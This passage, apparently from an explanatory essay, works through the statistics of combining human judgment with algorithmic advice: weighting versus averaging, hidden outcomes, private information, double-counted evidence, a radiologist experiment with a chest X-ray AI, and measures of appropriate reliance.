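Weighting beats averaging for every p below 4, the point at which the manager wrongly believes the algorithm is only as accurate as the manager. It beats full adoption for every p below about 2.7. Choosing is the best strategy when p is 3, because the manager picks the better source and gives it full weight, but when p is 5 the manager picks the worse source and gets no benefit from the algorithm. A weighted estimate never loses accuracy that abruptly, because it always gives the better source some weight.

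Weighting is harder to get right when the sources are close in accuracy. If the manager's typical error is 11 units and the algorithm's is 10, the manager must judge the ratio of variances to within about a fifth to do better than averaging. Even if the manager knew the exact ratio, weighting would reduce the error variance by less than 1% compared with averaging, so averaging is the sensible choice. Bednarik and Schultze reach the same general conclusion, favoring weighting when the difference in ability is at least moderate and averaging when it is small or hard to detect.

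They note that people usually underestimate the quality of advice but tend to overestimate it when a task seems very difficult or when they are anxious. They also assume that the advice's errors are independent of one's own, so they may understate how much overrating oneself increases error. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the manager who gives the advice a weight of 0.57 has an error variance of 155, compared with 100 for adopting the advice fully.

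### Choosing or averaging

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) observe that people tend either to choose one of two estimates, giving the other no weight, or to average them. According to Bednarik and Schultze, participants in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose in close to half of the cases and averaged in about a fifth. Soll and Larrick compare the two strategies with a model called PAR, named after the probability of detecting the better source, the gap in accuracy between the sources, and the redundancy of the information behind the two estimates.

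The model measures accuracy by average absolute error. For unbiased, normal errors, this is about 0.8 times the typical error, so comparing typical errors is enough. Suppose the manager correctly identifies the algorithm as the better source with probability P. Choosing one source then gives a typical error of 10P + 20(1 − P) units, averaged over right and wrong choices. The midpoint has a typical error of 11.2 units if the errors are independent and 13.2 if their correlation is 0.5. Choosing is therefore more accurate only if P is above 88% in the first case and 68% in the second.

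If the algorithm's typical error is 15 units, averaging independent estimates reduces it to 12.5, which beats choosing even if the manager always picks the algorithm. With a correlation of 0.5, the midpoint's typical error is 15.2, and choosing is better if P is above 96%. Choosing is therefore better when the gap in accuracy is large, the better source is easy to identify and the two estimates are highly correlated. A bias that both sources share also favours choosing, because averaging can't cancel it. Soll and Larrick were surprised at how often averaging came out ahead, and in most of their comparisons frequent averagers also did better than frequent choosers.

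The gain from averaging comes from pairs of estimates that fall on either side of the truth, like the two Suez dates. Larrick and Soll call this "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Their experiments confirmed that people often expect the average of two estimates to be only as accurate as the average judge. Someone who believes that will try to pick the better source instead.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

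Professional forecasters can estimate weights from long records, but simple averages have often done as well or better. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and found near-unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. In one competition, researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series and combined the results in two ways, of which the simple average performed better. Clemen also reports that Newbold and Granger (1974) and Winkler and Makridakis (1983) found it better to ignore estimated correlations when calculating weights.

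The reason, as with the econometric models, is that estimated weights are unstable, especially when the record is short. Suppose the manager calculates the weight that would have worked best on n past products and uses it on the next one. For two unbiased sources with jointly normal errors, estimating the weight adds V(w*)/(n − 2) to the expected squared error, where V(w*) is the error variance at the true optimal weight. Averaging avoids this added error, but it adds a fixed amount of its own because one half isn't the optimal weight.

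In the example, the variance at the optimal weight, V(w*), is 80, and averaging adds 45 to it. An estimated weight based on four past products adds 40, so it already beats averaging. If the algorithm is only slightly better than the manager, with a typical error of 18 units, the optimal weight is 0.55 and V(w*) is 179. Averaging then adds only 2 units of variance, and the estimated weight beats it only with a record of at least 92 products.

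Weights are harder to estimate well when there are more sources. Estimating the weights for k forecasts from n past cases increases the expected squared error by a fraction (k − 1)/(n − k), so weighting ten forecasts on the evidence of twenty past cases adds 90%. Hogarth and Karelaia, who compare regression with equal weights in binary choices, list the ratio of predictors to observations among the main factors that determine which predicts better. Bednarik and Schultze argue that a person with one advisor has an easier task than a forecaster with many, because the person has only one ratio to judge. This is a good reason not to extend the preference for simple averages to every manager with an algorithm.

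A person with a short record can also use evidence from larger tests. Suppose tests on thousands of products have shown that the algorithm's error variance is 100, and the manager, whose true error variance is 400, has checked only ten of their own forecasts. An estimate from ten cases is typically off by about 45%, so the manager's variance might be estimated at 220 or 580. Those estimates would put a weight of 0.69 or 0.85 on the algorithm, and if the errors are independent, neither weight gives a combined error variance above 87. Ten outcomes are enough here because the gap in accuracy is large. Where the gap may be small, a weight of one half is a good starting point, and a few early successes or failures shouldn't change it much.

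### How long a record is long enough?

In yes-or-no judgments, small differences in accuracy take a very long time to detect. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 out of 100 loan cases right, an officer gets 75 right, and they disagree on 25. The algorithm is right in 15 of those 25 cases and the officer in 10. In the other 75, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't show which is more accurate.

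Let d be the share of cases on which they disagree and δ the difference in accuracy. The number of shared cases that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the conventional 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

With d = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, n is about 780 cases, including about 195 disagreements. An officer who learned the outcomes of five cases a week would need three years to collect that many. If the officer and the algorithm disagreed on only 10% of cases, about 310 cases would be enough, because the measured difference in accuracy would vary less by chance. Testing them on separate sets of cases would take nearly 1,100 cases for each.

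The officer can rely more on whichever source has the better record before the difference is statistically significant. But personal experience is weak evidence against a large test. Over 20 shared cases with five disagreements, the officer would have a better record than the more accurate algorithm almost a third of the time. By contrast, the manager's algorithm has half the manager's typical error. If their errors are independent, the algorithm would have the smaller average squared error over just five products about 92% of the time.

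### When some outcomes stay hidden

Even a long record may not help a person who sees only some of the outcomes. A biopsy shows whether the machine that recommended it was right, but if the doctor decides against one, nobody may find out. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who doesn't know whether a machine's judgment is better or worse than their own. This person makes what seems the best choice in each case and revises their opinion of the machine only after cases in which they acted.

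Suppose a better machine detects 90% of patients with a disease and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine detects 70% and raises a false alarm for 30%. A doctor has the better machine, but doesn't know which one it is, and follows its advice. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the machine recommends 180 biopsies, and half of them find the disease. Each confirmed alarm multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, but each false alarm divides them by 3. Confirmed and false alarms are equally common, so the doctor loses confidence in the machine even though it is performing as expected.

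Eventually the doctor starts relying on their own readings and orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine had cleared. Many of these biopsies show that the machine was right to clear the patient, which the doctor never saw while following it, and the doctor's confidence in it recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough (with these numbers, below about 33% of patients), the doctor's confidence in a better machine rises and falls forever, so the doctor regularly overrules the machine but never ignores it for good.

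A common disease can produce the opposite mistake. If 800 of the 1,000 patients have it, a doctor who follows the worse machine sees 560 confirmed alarms and 60 false ones. The machine also misses 240 patients with the disease, but they get no biopsy, so the doctor never learns of them. In this example, if more than about 65% of patients have the disease, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is better.

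The unverified cases contain information about which machine the doctor has. When the disease affects 10% of patients, the better machine recommends 180 biopsies per thousand patients and the worse one 340, so a doctor could tell them apart by counting recommendations. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a decision-maker who draws the right inferences from unverified cases always learns which machine they have. Giving extra weight to the machine's mistakes is a less reliable remedy. It can prevent false confidence in a worse machine, but too much extra weight leads the doctor to reject a better machine permanently.

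This mathematical result doesn't establish how often real doctors neglect the unverified cases. But it does offer a possible explanation, other than mistrust, for why people overrule machines, as de Véricourt points out in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023). Store managers face a milder version of the problem. When a product sells out, the sales record shows only how much was in stock, so a forecast far below what customers wanted can look accurate.

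### Can uncertainty excuse any weight?

There are so many reasons to doubt an algorithm that a manager could defend almost any weight after the fact. For every weight between 0 and 1, some level of doubt about the algorithm would make that weight optimal. If any level of doubt were acceptable, nobody could ever say that a person had relied on an algorithm too little.

The defence is much weaker if the manager has to quantify the doubt before seeing the outcomes. If errors are independent, giving the algorithm a weight of 0.3 is optimal only when its expected squared error is about 933. If scatter accounts for 100 of that, the manager's uncertainty about the algorithm's bias must have a standard deviation of 29 units, nearly three times the algorithm's typical error. The manager may have good grounds for that much doubt on the first day with an untested algorithm, but not after ten outcomes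 in which the forecasts were right on average, because that is enough data to estimate the bias to within about 3 units either way.

The same doubt may apply to the manager's own forecasts. If conditions have changed, the manager's experience may be as out of date as the algorithm's data. If each forecast could independently be biased by 29 units, the best weight on the algorithm is 0.57, almost double the manager's 0.3. If the change would affect both forecasts in the same way, the best weight returns to 0.8.

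Doubt about the correlation between the two sources' errors cannot justify a weight below one half either. If both sources are unbiased, the optimal weight on the algorithm is below one half only when its expected error variance is larger than the manager's, whatever the correlation. A manager who moves less than halfway towards the algorithm is therefore claiming to be the better forecaster, after accounting for all the doubts about both, and can check that claim against the record.

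## When the person knows something the algorithm does not

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured algorithms, also gave the standard example of when to overrule one. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but he broke his leg this morning and the formula has no input for broken legs. Someone who knows about the leg should disregard the prediction, however accurate the formula has been on other evenings.

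A store manager might know about a street festival outside the shop when the algorithm learns only from past sales. The festival is private information because it helps predict demand and the manager knows about it, but the algorithm doesn't use it. A manager usually has more of this information about some products than others, which is a reason to follow the algorithm closely on some products and hardly at all on others.

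### One weight for every product

Suppose one product in ten depends on a local event that the manager knows about. The manager forecasts those products well and the algorithm forecasts them badly, but the algorithm is much better on the rest. The figures below keep the typical error across all products at 20 units for the manager and 10 for the algorithm, and assume that their errors are independent.

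| Products | Algorithm's error variance | Manager's error variance | Best weight on the algorithm | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90%) | 60 | 440 | 0.88 | 52.8 | 56 |
| Local event (10%) | 460 | 40 | 0.08 | 36.8 | 296 |
| All | 100 | 400 | 0.80 on average | 51.2 | 80 |

A manager who knows only the overall figures would use a weight of 0.8 for every product and get an error variance of 80. Using 0.88 on ordinary products and 0.08 on event products reduces the variance to 51.2. The two parties' overall accuracy therefore determines only the average of the best weights, and only because the typical gap between their forecasts is the same for both kinds of product. If the gap were wider on event products, those products would count for more in the best single weight.

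The saving of 28.8 equals the variance of the best weights (0.0576) times the average squared gap between the forecasts (500).

The manager gets this benefit only by recognizing the right products. If the manager wrongly suspects an event and gives the algorithm a weight of 0.08 on an ordinary product, the error variance on that product is about 373. A manager who treats every suspicion as certain must be correct about 55% of the time to match a constant weight of 0.8. It is better to set the weight according to how likely the suspicion is to be correct. When half of the suspected events are real, the best weight for the algorithm on the suspected products is 0.48.

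### Adjusting a forecast instead of averaging two

Even the best weight can be a poor way to use private information. Suppose demand follows this equation:

demand = 100 + 3 × last week's sales + 75 if there is a festival

The algorithm has learned the first two terms but has no data on festivals. For a product that sold 37 units last week, it forecasts 211. A festival this week will add 75 units, so the best forecast is 286. The manager knows about the festival and correctly expects it to add 75 units, but is worse than the algorithm at reading past sales. The manager puts the rest of demand at 175, which makes the initial estimate 250.

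Any weighted average of the algorithm's 211 and the manager's 250 falls at least 36 units short of 286. A weight of 0.8 on the algorithm gives 219, which is worse than ignoring it. The manager should take the algorithm's 211 and add the 75 units for the festival. The weight on advice is then (286 − 250) / (211 − 250), or −0.92. A researcher who resets negative weights to 0, as Logg and colleagues did, would record that the manager ignored the algorithm, even though the manager used all of its forecast.

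Without the festival, the same manager would start at 175 and should adopt the algorithm's forecast of 211, giving it a weight of 1. If festivals affect one product in ten, the constant weight with the smallest expected squared error is about 0.78. With that weight, forecasts are 8 units too low in ordinary weeks, because the manager doesn't follow the algorithm closely enough, and 66 units too low in festival weeks, because the manager follows it too closely when the private information matters.

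In an online experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. For some products, participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they had anything valuable to add. The researchers call this "naïve advice weighting" and estimate that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

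People don't use exactly the same weight every time, as Yaniv's students showed. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that the variation doesn't follow private information closely enough. Someone with a mean weight of 0.8 might be using private information perfectly, as in the table, or not using it at all.

In a second experiment, they told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a prediction, and prediction error fell by 25%. The festival example shows why this can be enough, because to decide whether to add 75 units, the manager needs to know that the algorithm has no data on festivals, but doesn't need to know the 100 or the 3. A third experiment went further and steered people away from averaging, towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

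Another remedy is to change what organizations ask people for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that, when a person's judgment is an input to the algorithm, the person be asked how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of being asked for a full forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that the adjustment is more useful because human judgment contains random error.

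In the running example, suppose the algorithm's error variance of 100 consists of 64 from events it has no data on and 36 from everything else. Suppose the manager's 400 consists of 16 from misjudging the size of those events and 384 from misjudging the rest of demand, and that all these errors are independent. The best blend of the two full forecasts has an error variance of 80. If the manager instead gives only an adjustment for those events, which is added to the algorithm's forecast, the variance is 36 + 16 = 52. Blending does worse because the manager's full forecast combines a good estimate of the festival's effect with a bad estimate of ordinary sales, and any weight given to the forecast applies to both.

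The manager should still shrink noisy adjustments somewhat. With these figures, that means multiplying each one by 64/(64 + 16) = 0.8, which brings the variance to 48.8. A record of past adjustments and outcomes will show whether the adjustments tend to be too large, and it also helps test whether the manager has private information. If the adjustments are unrelated to the algorithm's errors, the manager has been adding noise.

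Unlike averaging, adjusting also risks counting the event twice. If the algorithm already had the festival in its data and forecast 286, a manager who adds 75 units gets 361. An algorithm can pick up part of an event's effect even without an entry for the event. If it uses advance orders, and these already account for 25 of the 75 extra units, the right adjustment is 50. The manager can see from a list of features that festivals aren't included, but still has to work out how much of the festival's effect the listed features capture.

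### Probabilities and evidence counted twice

When a person and an algorithm each estimate a probability, the best answer often falls outside the range between their estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong two weak signals can be together, using the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of patients who have the disease, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. Based on a flag from either one alone, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%.

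Two flags that each imply a 6.5% chance of disease should be combined using odds, since averaging them just gives 6.5% again. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds of disease start at 1 to 999. A flag is 70 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, and each flag multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. One flag raises the odds to 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%, and two raise them to 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1%.

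Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the rule is easiest to write with the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(final) = log-odds(person) + log-odds(algorithm) − log-odds(base rate)

We subtract the base rate once because both probabilities already include it. In natural logarithms, each flag alone gives log-odds of −2.66 and the base rate is −6.91, so the total is −2.66 − 2.66 + 6.91 = 1.59, or a probability of 83.1%, as before. This calculation is the benchmark for combining two probabilities when the signals behind them are independent given the truth. Here, that means that among patients who have the disease, knowing whether the doctor flagged a patient must not help predict whether the AI will, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it.

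Independence given the truth is a strong assumption when the doctor and the AI look at the same picture. At the other extreme, both may react to the same shadow, so the AI flags every patient the doctor flags. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who adds the log-odds anyway will expect 831 out of 1,000 such patients to have the disease, when only about 65 do.

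Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose that among the patients the doctor has flagged, the AI also flags 85% of the sick ones and 20% of the healthy ones. These figures are compatible with the AI's overall rates of 70% and 1%. The AI's flag then multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.20 = 4.25, far less than 70, and the probability rises to 23%. The doctor should still raise the estimate, but only about a fifth of the way to 83%.

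Sometimes the doctor should adjust the probability of disease in the opposite direction from the one the AI's score would suggest on its own. Suppose a different AI gives scores, and a middling score is four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. The doctor has seen a suspicious shadow and puts the probability of disease at 50%. Among patients with such a shadow, the sick usually get high scores, and a middling score is only half as common among the sick as among the healthy. A middling score should therefore lower the doctor's probability to 33%. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence will raise it to 80%.

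### What each party adds

An AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it can help a particular person. Amin and colleagues measure the help by the marginal value of the AI's information, which is how far the expected loss falls when someone who already makes the best use of their own information also makes the best use of the AI's. The same measure can be used for the value of the person's information to the AI. In the running example, the algorithm's forecast is worth 320 to the manager, since it lowers the error variance from 400 to 80, and the manager's forecast is worth 20 to the algorithm. With an error correlation of 0.5, the two values are 300 and 0. The manager's adjustment for local events was worth 48, more than twice as much as the manager's full forecast.

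For squared error and some other common measures, the actual gain from assistance provably equals the marginal value minus a penalty for using the information badly. A manager who gives the algorithm a weight of 0.27 gains about 180 of the available 320 and loses the other 140 to the penalty. The penalty can also exceed the marginal value.

An algorithm's advice has no marginal value to someone who already has all the information behind it. For example, suppose sales of new products average 200 units with a standard deviation of 20, and a buyer has a market report on each product with a typical error of 20. The average and the report are equally informative, so a buyer who reads 240 in the report should expect 220. An algorithm that uses only the same report predicts 240. If the buyer treats this prediction as a second, independent report, the buyer's estimate rises to 227, and over many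 products the error variance rises from 200 to 222.

The mistake does the manager less harm because the blend contains no base rate for the double-counted evidence to outweigh. Overlooking an error correlation of 0.5 raises the error variance only from 100 to 112. Double-counting does the most harm when people should stay close to a base rate, as they should with a rare disease.

Amin and colleagues describe shared evidence with a simple model in which the person and the AI each average some of the same small pieces of information. The manager's forecast could be the average of 25 pieces and the algorithm's of 100, each piece with an error variance of 10,000. If all of the manager's 25 are among the algorithm's 100, the error correlation is exactly 0.5, the point at which the manager's estimate deserves no weight. In this model, the manager can contribute only if they have a piece that the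 algorithm lacks. If the manager and the algorithm share 10 pieces, the best blend of their forecasts has an error variance of 91. Pooling the 115 distinct pieces would reduce it to 87, but this can't be done from the two averages alone because they don't show which pieces are shared.

In the model, overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even a person who double-counts does better with the AI than without it. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes that person's judgment worse, and a stronger one improves it. When overlap is high, the person alone does best while the AI is weak, and the AI alone does best once it is strong, so the person using the AI is never the best choice. If the AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap. These results assume normally distributed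 errors and one particular mistake, and it takes an experiment to find out whether professionals make that mistake.

### Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 were on staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. They diagnosed cases from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. For each condition, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up.

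The radiologists in the experiment always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so radiologists who saw the clinical history had information the AI did not. A cough, for example, can help a radiologist decide whether a cloudy patch on the X-ray is pus from pneumonia or blood, which would make cancer a more likely diagnosis.

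Radiologists are expensive, and it is hard to get the same person to judge the same patient independently with and without the AI, because people remember earlier cases. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to address these problems. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice. In the second, the 33 Vietnamese radiologists read all 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The results were similar across designs.

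Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai read every case with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad conditions, an opacity in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the area around it.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided reports scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists knew something the AI didn't. Among patients with the same AI score, they also gave higher probabilities to those who turned out to have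 the condition.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdicts. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, although the radiologists clearly used them, moving their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. They also took 4% longer with the predictions. Distrust was not widespread, as only 16% said in a survey at the end that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

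On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists who had been unsure more accurate, and those who had been confident that the condition was absent less accurate.

### Too little weight and too much double-counting

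Simple reluctance to follow the AI can't explain why its help made some judgments worse. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, ends up closer to the right probability than before. To find out what else went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the second and third designs:

log-odds(with AI) = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds(without AI)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Someone who combines the two sources correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and calculates the AI's evidence given what they have already seen. The researchers estimated this evidence with a machine-learning model trained to estimate how often the panel found a condition for each combination of the radiologist's unaided reports and the AI's predictions. They compared the result with the figure for someone who treats the AI's prediction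 as independent of their own reading.

The independent version fitted the radiologists' behaviour far better. Its misfit statistic was 3.25, against 32.2 and 29.3 for two versions in which radiologists allow for overlap, and the tests rejected both. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and treated it as though it came from a different X-ray.

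These numbers multiply evidence, so unlike weights on advice, they don't have to add up to 1. In the earlier example, a doctor at 50% gets a middling score from the AI. Counting the score as independent evidence takes the doctor to 80% at full weight and 59% at a weight of 0.26, but the correct answer was 33%. Underweighting reduces the error from double-counting here, but the doctor still moves in the wrong direction. When the AI has strong new evidence, underweighting only wastes some of it. If an independent prediction is 20 times as likely for a healthy patient as for a sick one, the same doctor should go from 50% to 5%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would only go down to about 31%.

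To check this explanation, the researchers sorted the radiologists' readings by how the naive use of the AI's evidence compares with the correct use. The next table shows how much AI assistance changed the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. The average gap was about 0.22, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Treating the AI's evidence as independent leads to | Share of readings | Observed change in the gap | Estimated change with correct use |
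|---|---|---|---|
| A move in the right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| A move in the right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| A move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Assistance helped in the first group and did harm in the third, as the explanation predicts. Weighted by the shares, the observed changes add up to almost exactly zero, while correct use would have produced an improvement of about 0.08, a third of the average gap. The radiologists lost nearly all of that improvement by combining the AI's advice badly with what they already knew.

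The estimates assume that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything in their reading that overlaps with the AI's, but a radiologist may well notice more in an image than a set of sliders records. The researchers also compared only a few ways of allowing for the overlap. Complete neglect fitted best among these, but some radiologists may still allow for a little of it. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved on average with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict which radiologists would benefit, but having accurate beliefs about one's own accuracy did.

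The radiologists made a mistake similar to that of the people who predicted demand for 20 products. People in both groups responded to the algorithm's output in much the same way regardless of what they already knew about the case.

### Dividing the cases

If people can't vary the weight well, an organization can do it for them by deciding who handles which case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, using only the AI's probability to assign each one. They counted a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and the AI's at nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is half as costly as a missed diagnosis, and they tried a wide range of dollar values for a missed diagnosis. The calculation uses the observed results directly, so it doesn't depend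 on the equation for how radiologists revise their beliefs.

For lung opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases in which the AI is uncertain, up to 51% of all cases. In most of the cases they take, they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. The prediction helps radiologists mainly when the AI is confident that nothing is wrong, but where it helps, the AI alone does even better and takes none of their time.

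Unaided radiologists make errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. Dividing cases in the way that minimizes errors lowers that figure and saves $4.90 of the $10 per patient. Giving every radiologist the AI's prediction would neither reduce errors nor save money.

If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence correctly, cases would be allocated very differently. Once a missed diagnosis cost much more than $100, a growing share of cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. At $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because in those cases the radiologist would only confirm its decision. The argument for keeping radiologists and the AI separate therefore depends on how radiologists now use the predictions, and training that corrected their mistakes would weaken it. The experiment's written instructions, video and fifty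 example cases weren't enough to correct those mistakes, but the radiologists had no long period of practice with feedback.

### The panel and the age of the AI

All of these results measure agreement with five experts, who could be wrong. The experts saw the clinical history and the AI didn't, which put the AI at a disadvantage whenever the history changed their minds. The results may also overstate the value of the history. If a doctor's note misled both the experts and the radiologists who read it, the experiment counted their shared mistake as an improvement. And if the AI found a real sign of disease that human readers tend to miss, the experiment counted that as an error.

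Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards. They used the other participants' assessments in place of the panel's, lowered the threshold for calling a condition present, kept the panel's average as a probability, and left out the cases on which the panel was unclear. The pattern of results held. These checks deal well with borderline cases and the choice of experts, but they all still rely on human readers, so none can detect an error that human readers share. The researchers chose a panel over definitive tests partly because doctors order such tests, where they exist, mainly for patients already suspected of having a condition.

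The AI dates from 2019, and the exact shares of cases assigned to it and to the radiologists are specific to that model. A more accurate image reader would probably take over some of the cases in which CheXpert was uncertain. A system that could also read the clinical history would remove part of the radiologists' advantage. It would also give them more evidence to count twice, because its prediction would already reflect that history.

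## Good reliance when the choice is to accept or reject

A loan officer who can only accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation must decide how often to follow the algorithm when the two disagree, and in which cases. The officer cannot give the recommendation a partial weight, such as 0.8. Much of the research on such decisions comes from computer science, where researchers usually call the advisor "an AI" and the standard of good behaviour "appropriate reliance".

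### Grading each decision by its outcome

By the most common definition, people rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one counts as under-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues refined this definition in 2023. They define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. They measure it with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The older definition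 includes these cases, so an officer who had already decided to approve a bad loan counts as over-relying if the AI also recommended it.

Suppose an officer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. If the officer can't tell which 70, the best policy is to accept every recommendation, because each rejection swaps a 70% chance of being right for a 30% chance. But if each decision is graded by its outcome, the officer makes 30 over-reliance errors and no under-reliance errors, which looks like blind trust.

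A second officer accepts 90 recommendations and rejects 10 at random, getting 63 right by accepting and 3 by rejecting, or 66 in all. The 34 errors are 27 wrong recommendations accepted and 7 right ones rejected. Nearly four-fifths of the errors are over-reliance by this standard, although the officer would do better by relying on the AI more. If a trainer urged more scepticism and the officer rejected more recommendations at random, every further 10 rejections would remove 3 over-reliance errors and add 7 under-reliance errors. The two kinds of error would be equal when the officer accepted 70 recommendations, but only 58 decisions would then be right.

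*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, points out the same contradiction in published research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But when researchers grade the same decisions by outcome, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, and conclude that people rely on the AI too much.

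### Grading the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the common definition "outcome-graded" reliance and objects that nobody can apply it until the result is known. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so under the outcome-graded definition, accepting the recommendation was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart.

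Their alternative is "strategy-graded" reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's recommendation when the AI is expected to do better than the person, and reject it otherwise. An unsure person who has been right 60% of the time acts appropriately by following an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in this case.

The right strategy depends on what the person can know. Someone who knows only the two track records should always follow the party with the better one, and so can never do better than that party. Details of the case can justify exceptions. In Fok and Weld's example, photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. The person can also use the recommendation itself to decide when to rely on the AI. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and check only the negative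 ones.

This standard is harder to apply than grading by outcome, because the researcher has to work out what the person could reasonably have expected. A person who tries to follow it may also misjudge which party is better, and Fok and Weld accept that performance can then fall.

### How often and in which cases

Guo and colleagues measure how good a person's strategy is. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's initial answer and the AI's, and compare it with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would have chosen with the same information.

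Suppose that 20 of the 100 disagreements involve applicants with foreign income, and the officer can recognize them. The AI is right in only 5 of these cases but in 65 of the other 80. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the officer follows the AI.
2. The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 70 right decisions.
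3. The rational benchmark is the score from the best use of the available information. The officer should accept the AI's recommendation in the 80 ordinary cases and reject it in the 20 with foreign income, which gives 65 + 15 = 80 right decisions. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 0.8.
4. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible at the officer's actual reliance level. An officer who rejects only 10 recommendations should take all 10 from the foreign-income cases, which gives 75 right decisions on average.

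The reliance loss is the gap between the rational and mis-reliant benchmarks, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the officer's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the rational benchmark and the baseline, here 10 decisions, so a loss of 1 equals everything the officer and the AI could gain by working together. The next table shows the losses as numbers of decisions, without this division.

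| Officer's policy | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the 20 foreign-income cases | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
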